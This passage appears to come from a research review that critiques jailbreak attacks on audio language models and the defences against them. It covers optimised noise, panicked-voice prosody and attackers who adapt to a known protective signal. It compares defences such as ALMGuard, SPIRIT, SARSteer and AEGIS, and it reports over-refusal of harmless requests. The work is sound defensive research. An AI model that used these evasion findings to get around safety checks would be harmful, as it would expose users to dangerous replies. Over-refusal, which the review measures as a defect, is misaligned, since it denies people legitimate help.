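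Removing the bands that mattered more to the attacks also tended to move the vectors further. Across the eight bands, the correlation between attacks stopped and vector movement rose from 0.57 at the projector's output to 0.88 at layer 30. With only eight bands, however, leaving one out could change the result noticeably. Random curves with the same smoothness also often rise as steeply (p = 0.183). Energy alone could create much of the correlation, because bands with more energy both move the vectors further when removed and matter more to the attack.

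A second analysis addressed the energy problem. It used the 399 requests on which the full noise had worked and treated each combination of request and band as a separate case:

log-odds that removal stops the attack = α + β log E + γ Δ + u

Here E is the band's energy, Δ is how far the vectors moved (on a scale normalised for each layer), and u accounts for some requests being easier to protect than others. The coefficient γ rose from 0.63 at the projector to 0.93 at layer 30, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.11 to 0.51. At equal energy, a one-unit larger movement therefore multiplied the odds of stopping the attack by about 1.9 at the projector and 2.5 at layer 30.

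This is better evidence that the association grows with depth, but it doesn't show that layer 30 causes harmful replies. Qwen2-Audio's language model has only 32 layers, so the audio vectors at layer 30 have almost no layers left in which to influence the reply. They may instead reflect what has already happened elsewhere in the model.

Chen and colleagues tried to find a causal layer by patching. For 12 recordings with one band of the noise missing, they copied in the audio vectors from the full attack, one layer at a time.

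| Layer of the patch | Share of attacks restored |
|---|---|
| Projector output | 83% |
| Layer 8 | 67–75% |
| Layer 12 | 33% |
| Layer 16 | 8% |
| Layers 18 to 30 | 0% |

The decline probably occurs because positions after the audio, including the one that starts the reply, have already collected information from the altered sound by the middle layers, so correcting the audio vectors after that changes little. It therefore doesn't prove that the attack takes place in the early layers. A control band gave a similar pattern, so the restoration wasn't specific to the band that mattered most, and each patch replaced the vectors for all the audio, not just the effect of one band. With 12 recordings, even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the experiment did not locate a causal layer.

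The layers involved fit with Foo and Lee's results. In one model, replacing the audio vectors stops working at around layer 16, and in another, the refusal margin starts to depend strongly on a single direction at around layer 14. The language model may be moving relevant information from the audio positions to the end of the prompt at about this depth. This is only a guess, since the experiments used different models, and one tested a jailbreak while the other tested refusals. Patching the audio vectors at all layers from a given depth onwards, or patching only the last position, would test it more directly.

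### Does the model work from an internal transcript?

The information that moves to the end of the prompt could be sound, words or a mixture. Foo and Lee found signs that words matter a lot. They fitted a second direction to written versions of the requests, using only the language model, and removed it while Qwen2.5-Omni processed the spoken ones. Removing it had 99% of the effect of removing the direction fitted to speech. Transfer from speech to text was weaker, at 73%. In a smaller test on 47 paraphrased requests, the effect was 75% of its usual size, so shared wording can't explain all of it. But every recording was a word-for-word reading of a text, so the model could have converted the speech into something like text and then used its existing refusal mechanism.

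In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) asks when speech language models behave like a speech recogniser feeding a text model. If the audio A adds almost no information about the right answer Y beyond its transcript T, written I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0, a model that works from the words should make the same decisions as the two-stage system, including the same mistakes. A fair comparison requires the same language model in both systems, so Billa paired the Whisper recogniser with the text model that each speech model was thought to contain.

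Ultravox was nearly equivalent to its matched system. The two agreed closely when sorting news stories into four topics (κ = 0.93), and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matched system, with κ between 0.54 and 0.85 on three tasks that need only the words. Billa attributes this to Qwen2-Audio's architecture, but the comparison may not have been properly matched, because it used Qwen2-7B rather than the older Qwen-7B that Chu and colleagues report using.

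Words also become readable inside the models. The logit lens decoded tokens at the audio positions of Ultravox's last layer, and 34% of them appeared in the real transcript. Billa gave this rough text to a separate copy of the text model. The copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (κ = 0.94) but barely at all on the sentiment of film reviews (κ = 0.14). A few keywords are enough to identify a topic, but losing a single "not" can reverse the sentiment of a review. Whether a request is harmful can also depend on small words, so a readable topic wouldn't show that the model has the whole request in text form.

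Billa then tried to prove that the models need these text representations by erasing 159 word-predicting dimensions from nine layers at once. Ultravox's accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9% to 0%, and Qwen2-Audio's also fell to 0%. Erasing 159 random dimensions left Ultravox at 78.9%. These results are unconvincing because guessing among four topics would give 25%, so a score of 0% suggests that the models had stopped producing valid answers. The erasure stayed active while they wrote, so it may have damaged their ability to write words as well as their record of the words they had heard.

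Sternberg and colleagues provide support that doesn't depend on erasure. Their models had no training in speech recognition, yet the spoken words became readable as text in the middle layers. How readable they were depended heavily on how the model was trained. Among the models they trained themselves, the logit lens recovered about 49% of the words when a text model was further trained on sentences that mixed speech with text. It recovered less than 4% when the same text model was trained on speech and text in separate examples. Since only some models develop an internal transcript, each model needs its own test.

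Foo and Lee had to exclude LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost no harmful spoken requests to begin with, although it rarely gives harmful replies to written ones. What its language model receives from the audio doesn't reliably trigger the refusals that text does.

### What a transcript would mean for maps of the sound

If a model's refusals depend on an internal transcript, sound can affect them only through the words, as in a cascaded voice assistant. A researcher could then learn much of what an attribution map of the audio would show by deleting words from a written transcript and rerunning the model on the text. This is faster and avoids masked audio, which is unfamiliar to the model. The map would still help find where noise makes the model transcribe a word wrongly.

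Tone of voice should have almost no effect in such a model, but this may not hold for Qwen2-Audio. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) kept the text of 95 prompts fixed and changed only the delivery. Successful jailbreaks rose from 4 with a neutral voice to 38 with a panicked one. Feng, Liu and colleagues found a far smaller effect of emotion in the same model, though the different prompts may explain part of the discrepancy. A transcript containing only the words can't account for the 34 additional jailbreaks unless the panicked voice also changed which words the model recognized.

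Optimised noise is the hardest attack to trace to a part of the model, because it could either change the model's internal transcript or leave the words intact and act directly on the later layers. Transcribing the attacked audio with Whisper doesn't show which happened, since the speech language model's internal transcript may differ from Whisper's.

A researcher could adapt Billa's test with the rough text by decoding the words from the speech model's own vectors during a successful attack and giving only those words to the text model. If the text model also complies, a changed transcript may be enough to explain the attack, and the attribution map should concentrate on the words that changed. If it refuses, the attack probably depends on something the decoded text leaves out. The decoding would have to be much more accurate than it was for Ultravox, and both models would have to refuse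 the same requests when the recordings are clean.

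## Can a map of the sound tell a defender what to change?

A defender with a map of the sound can remove parts of a recording or add to it. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a gradient map to decide where to add a protective signal. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes this method as masking or monitoring sensitive frequencies, which would make it a filter. Feng and colleagues more accurately classify it as a signal that triggers the model's own safety behaviour.

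### One signal for every recording

ALMGuard adds the same pattern δ to the mel spectrogram of every recording, harmful or harmless. Jin and colleagues assume that safety-trained models have "safety shortcuts", patterns of sound that push them towards refusing, much as optimised noise pushes them towards complying. To find such a pattern, they applied three attacks to 50 spoken harmful requests and optimised δ to increase the probability of the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request." The safety loss L_safe is the negative log-probability of that reply.

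A pattern spread over all 128 frequency bins of the spectrogram also disrupted ordinary speech. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on read English rose from 6.85% to 26.85%. Adding a speech-recognition term to the loss hardly helped, as the error rate was still 24.73%. The team therefore confined the pattern to a subset of bins, using the score

s_f = g_f^s / (g_f^a + ε)

Here g_f^s is the average size of the gradient of L_safe in bin f, g_f^a is the same average for Whisper's transcription loss on the recording, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The table shows the calculation for three made-up bins, ignoring ε.

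| Bin | Safety gradient | Speech-recognition gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |

ALMGuard ranks B above A because changing B does much less damage to speech recognition, even though the refusal is less sensitive to B. That is a reasonable trade-off for a defender. But the same rule ranks C first, and C has almost no effect on either loss. Jin and colleagues found that most bins barely affect either loss, so many of the scores may be ratios of two small numbers, and a small error in the denominator can change the ranking.

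They averaged the gradients over the training recordings and kept the 48 highest-scoring bins for three of their four models. The result is a map of average sensitivity by frequency, which doesn't show when a sound matters or which sound made a particular reply harmful.

The four models' maps looked much alike, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that the models have similar safety shortcuts. The similarity could also come from the score's denominator, which uses Whisper's speech-recognition loss for every model.

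### Results against noise and against wording

The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of 4.6% over four models. That figure matches the result for one attack, AdvWave, which adds optimised noise after the request. The average over all six attacks is 14.6%.

| Attack | Used to train the signal | No defence | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise after the request (AdvWave) | Yes | 53.5% | 4.6% |
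| Noise over the whole request (AdvWave-P) | Yes | 68.5% | 7.8% |
| One fixed noise before every request | No | 29.3% | 1.9% |
| Rewording by another language model | Yes | 39.1% | 26.3% |
| Persuasive wording | No | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | No | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| Average | | 41.6% | 14.6% |

The signal works well against noise, including a noise attack that the team left out of training, but much less well against persuasive wording. On Qwen2-Audio, persuasive requests succeeded 47.6% of the time without the defence and 46.2% with it, a difference of two requests out of 145.

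The published percentages fit counts out of all 520 requests, so the test probably included the 50 used for training. This hardly affects the result for AdvWave on Qwen2-Audio, where 3.1% corresponds to 16 harmful replies. Even if all 16 came from the other 470 requests, the rate would be 3.4%. All the results come from single runs, so small differences between defences mean little.

Random noise reduced AdvWave's success rate to 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio, close to the 3.1% with ALMGuard. On LLaMA-Omni, the rate was 54.8% with random noise and 2.9% with ALMGuard, so ordinary disruption alone does not explain the effect of ALMGuard's optimised signal on that model.

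### The effect on ordinary tasks

On Qwen2-Audio, the word error rate rose from 6.85% to 8.70%, about a quarter more errors, and the average quality score for answers to spoken questions fell from 6.25 to 5.69 on a ten-point scale. Jin and colleagues call this negligible. Lyra-Base improved slightly on both tests, and LLaMA-Omni's answer quality fell from 4.95 to 4.68.

Qwen2.5-Omni had the largest drop in answer quality, from 7.26 to 6.02. The team used all 128 bins for this model because smaller sets didn't stop reworded requests. The map therefore didn't affect this model's results, including the 0% success rate for AdvWave-P.

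These tests don't show how often the defended models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The signal was trained only on attacked harmful requests, with a single refusal as the target, so the loss didn't penalise refusing a harmless request.

### An attacker who knows the signal

Jin and colleagues also ran AdvWave against LLaMA-Omni with ALMGuard's protective signal in place, so that the attacker could optimise the noise to overcome it. ALMGuard lowered the success rate by only 11.9%. If that figure is in percentage points, the rate fell from 78.1% to about 66%, whereas it fell to 2.9% when the attacker didn't know about the defence.

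Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against each of the five other defences in the same test, so ALMGuard still did best. But a success rate of about two-thirds against ALMGuard is poor support for the paper's claim of strong robustness to adaptive attacks. An attacker who obtains a fixed signal can easily plan around it by treating it as part of the model. The team didn't repeat this test on the other three models.

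### What the generalisation bound assumes

Jin and colleagues give a mathematical argument that the signal should also work on new recordings and new attacks. Let R̂(δ) be the average safety loss on n training recordings and R(δ) the expected loss on jailbreaks in real use. Their bound is

R(δ) ≤ R̂(δ) + √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − α. Three attacks on 50 requests give n = 150, so for α = 0.05 the added term is √(3.69 / 300) ≈ 0.11.

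The bound holds only if the training recordings are independent samples of the jailbreaks that the model will receive in use. The recordings instead come from three chosen attacks on the same 50 requests. An attack invented later doesn't come from the training distribution, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

It also requires δ to be fixed before anyone looks at the recordings, but the team optimised δ on them. The training loss is therefore probably lower than the loss would be on new recordings. Measuring the loss on new recordings would solve this problem.

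Finally, the loss has to lie between 0 and 1. The proof divides each token's loss by ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, as if ln V were the maximum loss. But ln V is the loss when every token is given the same probability, and a worse prediction has a higher loss. With 150,000 tokens, ln V is 11.9, but a token given a probability of one in ten million has a loss of 16.1. Capping the loss would fix the proof.

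Even with these repairs, the guarantee would be loose. A scaled loss of 0.11 corresponds to 0.11 × 11.9 ≈ 1.3 per token, so a training loss of zero could still leave each token of the refusal with a typical probability of only 27%.

A separate bound caps the damage done to ordinary tasks. It multiplies two unmeasured constants by the number of bins, the number of time steps and the maximum size of the signal. For a 30-second input, the product of the last three is 48 × 3,000 × 0.5 = 72,000, so the bound is useful only if the constants are tiny.

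### Does the choice of bins matter?

Comparing signals of different widths on Qwen2-Audio shows what the mask contributes. The 16-bin figures come from a preliminary experiment.

| Bins in the signal | Word error rate | AdvWave-P success | Reworded requests, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.85% | 80.8% | 45.0% |
| 16 | 7.61% | 12.5% | between 34.9% and 45.0% |
| 48 | 8.70% | 11.7% | 34.9% |
| 128 | 26.85% | 12.7% | 27.5% |

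The mask protects speech recognition but doesn't make the model safer. Using 16 bins works about as well as using 128 against AdvWave-P, and the full-width signal works better than the masked one against reworded requests.

This doesn't show that the map found the right bins. A signal in 48 bins changes less of the spectrogram than one in 128, so it should do less damage whichever bins it uses. Jin and colleagues report no comparison with 48 bins chosen at random. That comparison would require optimising a new signal for each of many random sets, then measuring attack success, word error rate and over-refusal. Testing the 48 bins with the lowest speech-recognition gradients would also help. If they did as well as ALMGuard's choice, the safety gradient would not be improving the selection.

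Chen and colleagues ran a related test in their frequency audit, using the ALMGuard mask that Jin and colleagues released for Qwen2-Audio. They weakened AdvWave-P's noise in the bins the mask selects, which removed about 10% of the noise's energy. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random sets of bins, matched for bandwidth and removed energy. The attack succeeded 15% of the time when they suppressed the mask's bins and 17% of the time on average when they suppressed random ones.

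The difference is about ten requests out of 520, and the random sets ranged from 15.0% to 18.7%. ALMGuard's bins therefore weakened the attack about as much as the most damaging random set. With only 20 random sets, a choice no better than random would come out lowest about one time in 21. Chen and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

They also point out that the test doesn't evaluate ALMGuard's bins for their intended use, which is carrying a protective signal. The bins where an attacker's noise is most effective may not be the ones where a protective signal is most effective. The audit also did not alter the speech, so the bins gained no advantage from being unimportant for speech recognition, which is half the reason ALMGuard chose them.

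### An unfavourable outside comparison

Liao and colleagues compared their defence, AEGIS, with earlier ones, including ALMGuard. They retrained ALMGuard on their own data and ran it on Qwen2-Audio.

| Benchmark | Unsafe replies, no defence | Unsafe replies, retrained ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AJailBench | 12.55% | 13.09% |
| JALMBench | 16.70% | 22.73% |
| SACRED-Bench | 42.45% | 43.55% |

The changes on AJailBench and SACRED-Bench are within sampling error, even if the team tested every recording in the parts of the benchmarks they used. The six-point rise on JALMBench is less likely to be sampling error. It is about three standard errors if they tested every recording, though a smaller test set would make it less certain. Over-refusal also rose by 12 points, from 36.8% to 48.8%, so the signal made the model refuse more harmless requests without making it safer.

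ALMGuard's success against noise in the original study and its failure on these benchmarks can both be real, because the two studies used different attacks. The benchmarks contain disguised wording, several languages and conversations between speakers, and AdvWave isn't among the attacks tested. Even in the original study, ALMGuard did little to protect Qwen2-Audio against persuasive wording.

Retraining is another possible reason. Liao and colleagues don't report how many bins they used or how strong the signal was, and settings that suit noise attacks may work poorly for other attacks. The studies also used different judges: Jin and colleagues used a model fine-tuned to evaluate refusals, the ALMGuard test in the audit used Llama-3-8B, and Liao and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B. The percentages are therefore comparable only within each study.

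Both teams that proposed defences had an interest in the outcome, since each compared its own method with others and ranked it first overall. Chen and colleagues had no competing defence, but they tested only the bins. An independent team would need to test the released signal and a retrained one against both noise and wording attacks, using the same judge and harmless requests.

### Filtering out a band

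A defender can also use a frequency map to choose which band to remove, targeting the one an attack needs most. Filtering is an old defence in speech recognition. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes earlier work in which a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above a cutoff, recovered the original label for 90.11% of one known attack's examples. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) justifies filtering on the grounds that a narrower frequency range leaves an attacker less room to add noise.

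A real filter also changes the speech. If S is the speech at some frequency, N is the noise and m is the fraction that the filter lets through, the output is

m(S + N) = mS + mN

Chen and colleagues tested only S + mN. The band they found most important, above 5,613 Hz, also contains some of the hiss of an "s", so filtering it would weaken the attack but also blur consonants. A defender would have to test the filter on harmless requests too.

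Speech recognisers can adapt to missing frequencies. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition* trained its recogniser on filtered recordings, and *Dompteur* (2021) reports signs that keeping only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz might improve recognition. These results don't establish that an existing speech language model would understand filtered speech equally well. Retraining it on filtered speech could also change when it refuses.

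The map of the attack also gives little help in choosing which band to remove. Removing any of the eight bands in the audit stopped most of the attacks, so a defender facing only this noise should remove the band that matters least for recognizing speech. Finding that band requires a map of speech recognition.

An attacker who knows about a filter can also adapt by optimising new noise for the frequencies that remain. *Dompteur* makes this point about its own band-pass filter. In the audit's small pilot, new noise confined to a random half of the frequencies still usually succeeded. A filter that removes everything above 5,613 Hz would leave about 70% of the frequencies, though the pilot isn't an exact test of such a filter because its random halves were scattered over the whole spectrum.

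*WaveGuard* (2021), a defence for speech recognisers, looks for attacks by checking whether a transformation such as filtering changes the transcript. The paper treats tests against attackers who don't know about the defence as insufficient, so it adds one in which the attacker optimises the noise to keep the transcript the same before and after the transformation. A filter for a speech language model needs the same kind of test, with the attacker free to redesign the noise after the defender has chosen which frequency band to filter.

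If the model can still understand a request after filtering, even a filter that passed would let through any harmful content in the words, which can itself lead to harmful replies.

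## Can a map of the model tell a defender where to intervene?

Editing the model's internal vectors, unlike filtering the sound, could work against both harmful words and added noise, because the words and the noise can affect the reply only through those vectors. A defender might use a map of the model to choose which neurons, directions or layers to edit. The map is useful only if editing the places it marks works better than editing the same amount of the model elsewhere, and researchers have rarely made that comparison.

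### Restoring the neurons that noise disturbs

Djanibekov and colleagues based their defence, SPIRIT, on the hypothesis that noise attacks work through a small set of neurons that are unusually sensitive to noise. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs at each position in the sequence. The team compared the activations for the clean and attacked versions of a recording, and scored each neuron by

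ΔA_i = (1/L) Σ_n |A_i(attacked, n) − A_i(clean, n)|

where A_i is the activation of neuron i, n is a position in the sequence and L is the number of positions. A neuron with activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 for the clean recording and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 for the attacked one changes by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, so its score is 0.4.

They then changed the top few per cent of neurons in either the audio encoder or the language model. Patching replaces an activation with its value from the clean run, shifting adds 1 to it, and pruning sets it to zero. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-Audio. A GPT-4 model scored usefulness from 1 to 10 on questions about speech, sounds and music. The word error rates are for two sets of read English, one easier and one harder.

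| Defence | Safe replies to attacked speech | Usefulness | Word error rate, easier | Word error rate, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% | 5.25% |
| Weak random noise | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.25% | 21.30% |
| Denoising | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% | 6.80% |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.86% | 6.27% |
| Shifting 0.1% of encoder neurons | 99.7% | 5.97 | 85.93% | 90.68% |
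| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.15% | 5.89% |
| Patching 20% of language-model neurons | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.66% | 6.69% |

Denoising the recording, which needs no map of the model, stopped more attacks than patching 5% of the language model's neurons. But patching kept the model as useful as before, while denoising lowered its usefulness score by half a point. Denoising also lowered the base version's accuracy on an emotion-recognition test, from 54.6% without a defence to 49.9%, compared with 56.1% when 5% of the neurons were patched.

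The advantage in speech recognition is less consistent. On the easier recordings, patching 10% or 20% of the language model's neurons caused more errors than denoising did. The usefulness scores come from a tenth of the benchmark, about 200 questions, so a difference of a few hundredths isn't meaningful.

### Two tests of two different systems

In the safety tests, the patched activations came from the clean recording, which a deployed system doesn't have. If a defender copied every activation from the clean run, the model would give its reply to the clean recording, and in this study those replies were never harmful. The 96.3% therefore shows that patching 5% of the language model's neurons is usually enough to restore a safe reply, but it doesn't measure how often the defence would work in practice.

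For the usefulness tests, Djanibekov and colleagues took the activations from a denoised copy of the incoming recording, as a real system would have to, so the 96.3% and the 6.80 come from different systems. Patching from denoised audio may also stop most attacks, since denoising alone does, but the study doesn't report a safety result for that setup.

The method also triples the compute needed for inference, not counting the denoiser, presumably because the model must process both the incoming recording and the denoised copy, then run again with the patched activations.

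Some of the safe replies may be nonsense, because the scoring is based on phrases of agreement and refusal. Shifting only 0.1% of the encoder's neurons gave 99.7% safe replies, but it also made the model transcribe most words incorrectly, so the model had probably stopped understanding the requests. One reply presented as a successful defence on LLaMA-Omni repeats a phrase about legally paying taxes until it breaks off.

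### Does the ranking matter?

An appendix to the SPIRIT paper compares the top-ranked neurons with randomly chosen ones. Djanibekov and colleagues report that the top-ranked neurons give a more effective defence "much more quickly", meaning the defender has to change fewer of them. They present the results in charts, without a table of values. The comparison is a strength of the paper, since the original ALMGuard study had none for its frequency bins.

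But two groups with the same number of neurons can differ in how much the noise changed them. Suppose the noise changes five neurons by 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Patching the top-ranked neuron undoes 10/14, or 71%, of the total change, while patching a random one undoes 20% on average. Patching the top-ranked neuron would therefore have a larger effect even if every unit of change contributed equally to the harmful reply. The frequency audit by Chen and colleagues had the same problem, because the band that mattered most also held the most energy. A better control would add random neurons until they accounted for as much of the change as the top 5%.

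The score also has no attribution target, because it measures how far the noise moves a neuron's activation rather than how much the refusal margin depends on that neuron. It therefore ranks a neuron that reacts strongly to hiss but has no effect on the reply above one that moves slightly but makes "Sure" much more likely. Multiplying each change by the gradient of the refusal margin with respect to the activation would account for this and need only one backward pass per recording.

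The encoder results give little evidence about location, because almost any disturbance there stopped the attack. Patching, shifting and pruning all gave at least 99% safe replies. It is also unclear how much of the encoder Djanibekov and colleagues pruned, because they labelled the same three pruning results 1%, 2% and 3% in their preprint but 5%, 10% and 20% in the final paper.

In the language model, the type of intervention made a large difference. With the top 5% of neurons, patching gave 96.3% safe replies, shifting 68.4% and pruning 60.2%. Restoring the activations to their clean values worked much better than disturbing them, so those values probably carry information the model needs to refuse. Other neurons may carry the same information.

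### Steering every reply towards refusal

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, edit a direction instead of a set of neurons. They ran a model on 100 spoken harmful requests, with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." At each layer, they subtracted the average vector without the sentence from the average vector with it, which gave a vector, v, that points towards refusal.

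Adding v to the model's vectors would also make it refuse more harmless requests. To limit this, the team made a harmless version of each request that kept most of its words, such as asking how to get an official bank statement instead of how to fake one. They used principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which the vectors for these harmless requests varied most, then removed those directions from v:

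v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

where the columns of U are the ten directions. This is the same operation as direction ablation, applied to the steering vector instead of to the model's own vectors. While the model writes its reply, SARSteer adds 0.1 × v⊥ at every layer, so it uses no map of which layers matter.

It also adds the same vector whether a request is harmful or harmless. Lin and colleagues argue that this spares harmless requests because steering changes the logit for refusal by about

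0.1 × (w · v⊥)

where w is the gradient of that logit for the request in question. If w lies entirely within the ten removed directions, the change is zero. But principal component analysis finds the directions in which harmless requests differ from one another, and the refusal logit may depend on other directions. The argument assumes that it doesn't.

To support this, the team measured how far each request's own vector points along v⊥, which is a different quantity. Harmful and harmless requests differed by 0.47 standard deviations. If the values are normally distributed, a random harmful request and a random harmless one would be in the right order only about 63% of the time. An experiment that left out the removal step provides better evidence. The attack success rate stayed about the same, but the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones got worse.

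### Smaller gains on newer models

Lin and colleagues tested SARSteer on 250 new pairs of harmful and harmless spoken requests. Their balanced refusal rate is the average of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it doesn't refuse.

| Model | Attack success rate, before | After | Balanced refusal rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 10.8% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
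| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 10.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% | 31.2% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 5.2% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 69.2% |

The large improvement on Qwen2-Audio didn't carry over to the last three models, which are newer. The balanced rate fell slightly on Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Mini.

A balanced rate can also hide over-refusal. A model scores 80% if it refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, but also if it refuses every harmful request and 40% of harmless ones. Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio refused 21.6% of the harmless requests. The study doesn't report this figure for Qwen2-Audio with SARSteer, but it does for the three newer models, which refused between 0.8% and 1.6%.

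### A direction with the wrong sign

Lin and colleagues derived their direction from a typed refusal because two directions from speech had failed. One was the average vector for harmless speech minus the average for harmful speech. Adding it to Qwen2-Audio's vectors raised the attack success rate from 51.6% to 84.0%. The team concluded that the vectors a model computes from speech can't provide a workable direction for steering towards safety.

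Foo and Lee's experiments suggest a simpler explanation. They found that adding the average representation of harmful speech minus that of harmless speech made Qwen2.5-Omni lean more towards refusing. Lin and colleagues added the opposite vector, which moves a harmful request towards the model's representations of harmless ones, so a model would be expected to answer more harmful requests. Foo and Lee's result also shows that a direction derived from speech can affect refusal.

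The sign doesn't explain the other failure. That direction was the average for harmful requests the model refused minus the average for those it answered. It raised Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate to 90.8% but lowered Voxtral-Mini's from 34.0% to 26.8%, a bigger reduction than SARSteer achieved on that model.

### A gate that determines when to intervene

Liao and colleagues designed AEGIS to change the model's vectors only when a request seems dangerous. It builds on their finding that a probe on the middle layers can tell successful jailbreaks from harmless requests, even though the model doesn't refuse the jailbreaks.

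A small network called the gate reads the vector at the last position of the prompt, in a middle layer that the team chose for each model by probing. It outputs a risk score g between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, small trained components called adapters change the vectors in later layers:

h ← h + α g B(A(h))

A and B are small matrices, and α sets the strength of the change. The system increases α until the reply meets a criterion for refusal. Liao and colleagues trained the gate and the adapters together on jailbreaks and harmless requests, leaving the original model unchanged.

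Across six models and three jailbreak benchmarks, the defence reduced the average share of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4%. When the team left the tested benchmark out of training, the average fell from 17.9% to 2.6%, which is a fairer estimate of how the defence would handle new attacks. Performance varied widely between models. Under this second condition, Voxtral Small's unsafe rate fell only from 18.9% to 10.3% on one benchmark and from 22.8% to 13.2% on another.

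Over-refusal rose by 6.3 points on average, which Liao and colleagues call marginal. It nearly doubled for Gemma 4 E4B, from 10.8% to 21.2%, but rose by only half a point for VITA-1.5. The average rise was 6.9 points when the tested benchmark was left out of training.

### Choosing when and choosing where

Liao and colleagues also tested two variants of AEGIS on Qwen2-Audio, again leaving the tested benchmark out of training. One has adapters in all layers, apparently without a gate. The other has them only in the later layers and applies them to every input.

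| Variant | Unsafe, AJailBench | Unsafe, JALMBench | Unsafe, SACRED-Bench | Rise in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters in all layers | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 22.1 points |
| Adapters in later layers, always on | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 21.9 points |
| Adapters in later layers, with gate | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.3 points |

Adding the gate reduced the rise in over-refusal by 16.6 points without making the model noticeably less safe. Restricting the adapters to the later layers reduced that rise by 0.2 points. Almost all of the measured benefit therefore comes from choosing when to intervene rather than which layers to change.

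This only partly tests location, because the variant with adapters in all layers includes the later ones, and training could have made it rely mostly on those. Putting adapters only in early layers, or in the same number of randomly chosen layers, would show whether the later layers are better.

The rule for increasing α makes location matter even less. Once the gate flags a request, the system strengthens the change until the model refuses, so the outcome depends mainly on whether the gate was right. Liao and colleagues don't report a comparison with a simpler defence that keeps the gate and returns a fixed refusal whenever it flags a request. If that defence did equally well, the adapters would be unnecessary.

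The probing map might still show a defender where to read the risk score. Testing that would require training gates at other layers, and a gate that receives only the sound. An internal gate isn't always necessary, because the sound alone was enough to detect the noise attack in Chen and colleagues' audit.

Detecting jailbreaks from outside the model can be difficult. Feng and colleagues placed a separate guard, VoiceShield, in front of ten open models. It cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts read aloud from 17.6% to 0.4%, but an attack that tries many voices and languages still succeeded 44.1% of the time, down from 45.8%. With the guard, the models also refused 30.7% of harmless requests, up from 17.1%. Nobody has tested VoiceShield and the AEGIS gate on the same recordings.

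### The defences side by side

ALMGuard did badly in Liao and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2-Audio, which also covered several other defences. They also retrained SARSteer on their own data. Each over-refusal rate in the table is the reported rise plus the undefended model's 36.8%.

| Defence | Unsafe, AJailBench | Unsafe, JALMBench | Unsafe, SACRED-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
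| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | 36.8% |
| Defensive system prompt | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | 48.8% |
| Transcribing the speech first | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | 38.2% |
| SARSteer | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | 78.4% |
| AEGIS, tested benchmark left out | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | 42.1% |

SARSteer made the model safer on all three benchmarks, but the model then refused more than three-quarters of harmless requests. That is far more than in the original study, where the balanced rate of 80% means that Qwen2-Audio refused at most 40%. The two teams used different harmless requests, and Liao and colleagues don't report how strongly they steered. Directions fitted to different sets of recordings may also need different strengths.

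Transcribing the speech first is a defence that needs no internal map, but its results varied with the kind of attack. It nearly eliminated unsafe replies on SACRED-Bench, where several speakers share a conversation, with little extra over-refusal. On JALMBench it almost doubled unsafe replies, possibly because the model understood some requests better as text.

RRS and OmniSteer, two defences that retrain the model, each lowered the unsafe rate by no more than four points on any benchmark. AEGIS clearly did best, though its designers ran the comparison.

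### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

General tests of usefulness can miss over-refusal because they contain few requests that sound dangerous. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in text models. It collected 400 harmful requests that particular models had answered. For each one, the researchers generated 19 harmful variants and ten similar but harmless requests, five with the same structure and five that reused its dangerous words.

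They tested four steering methods on four models, with 50 of the harmful requests for each. AST pushes every input towards refusal. CAST applies the same kind of push only when the model's vectors match a condition, much as AEGIS uses its gate. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the push to suit the input. The table shows the published results averaged over the four models. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

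| Method | Harmful requests and variants refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | |
| AST | 90.3% | 51.6% | −16.5 points |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | −1.3 points |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 points |

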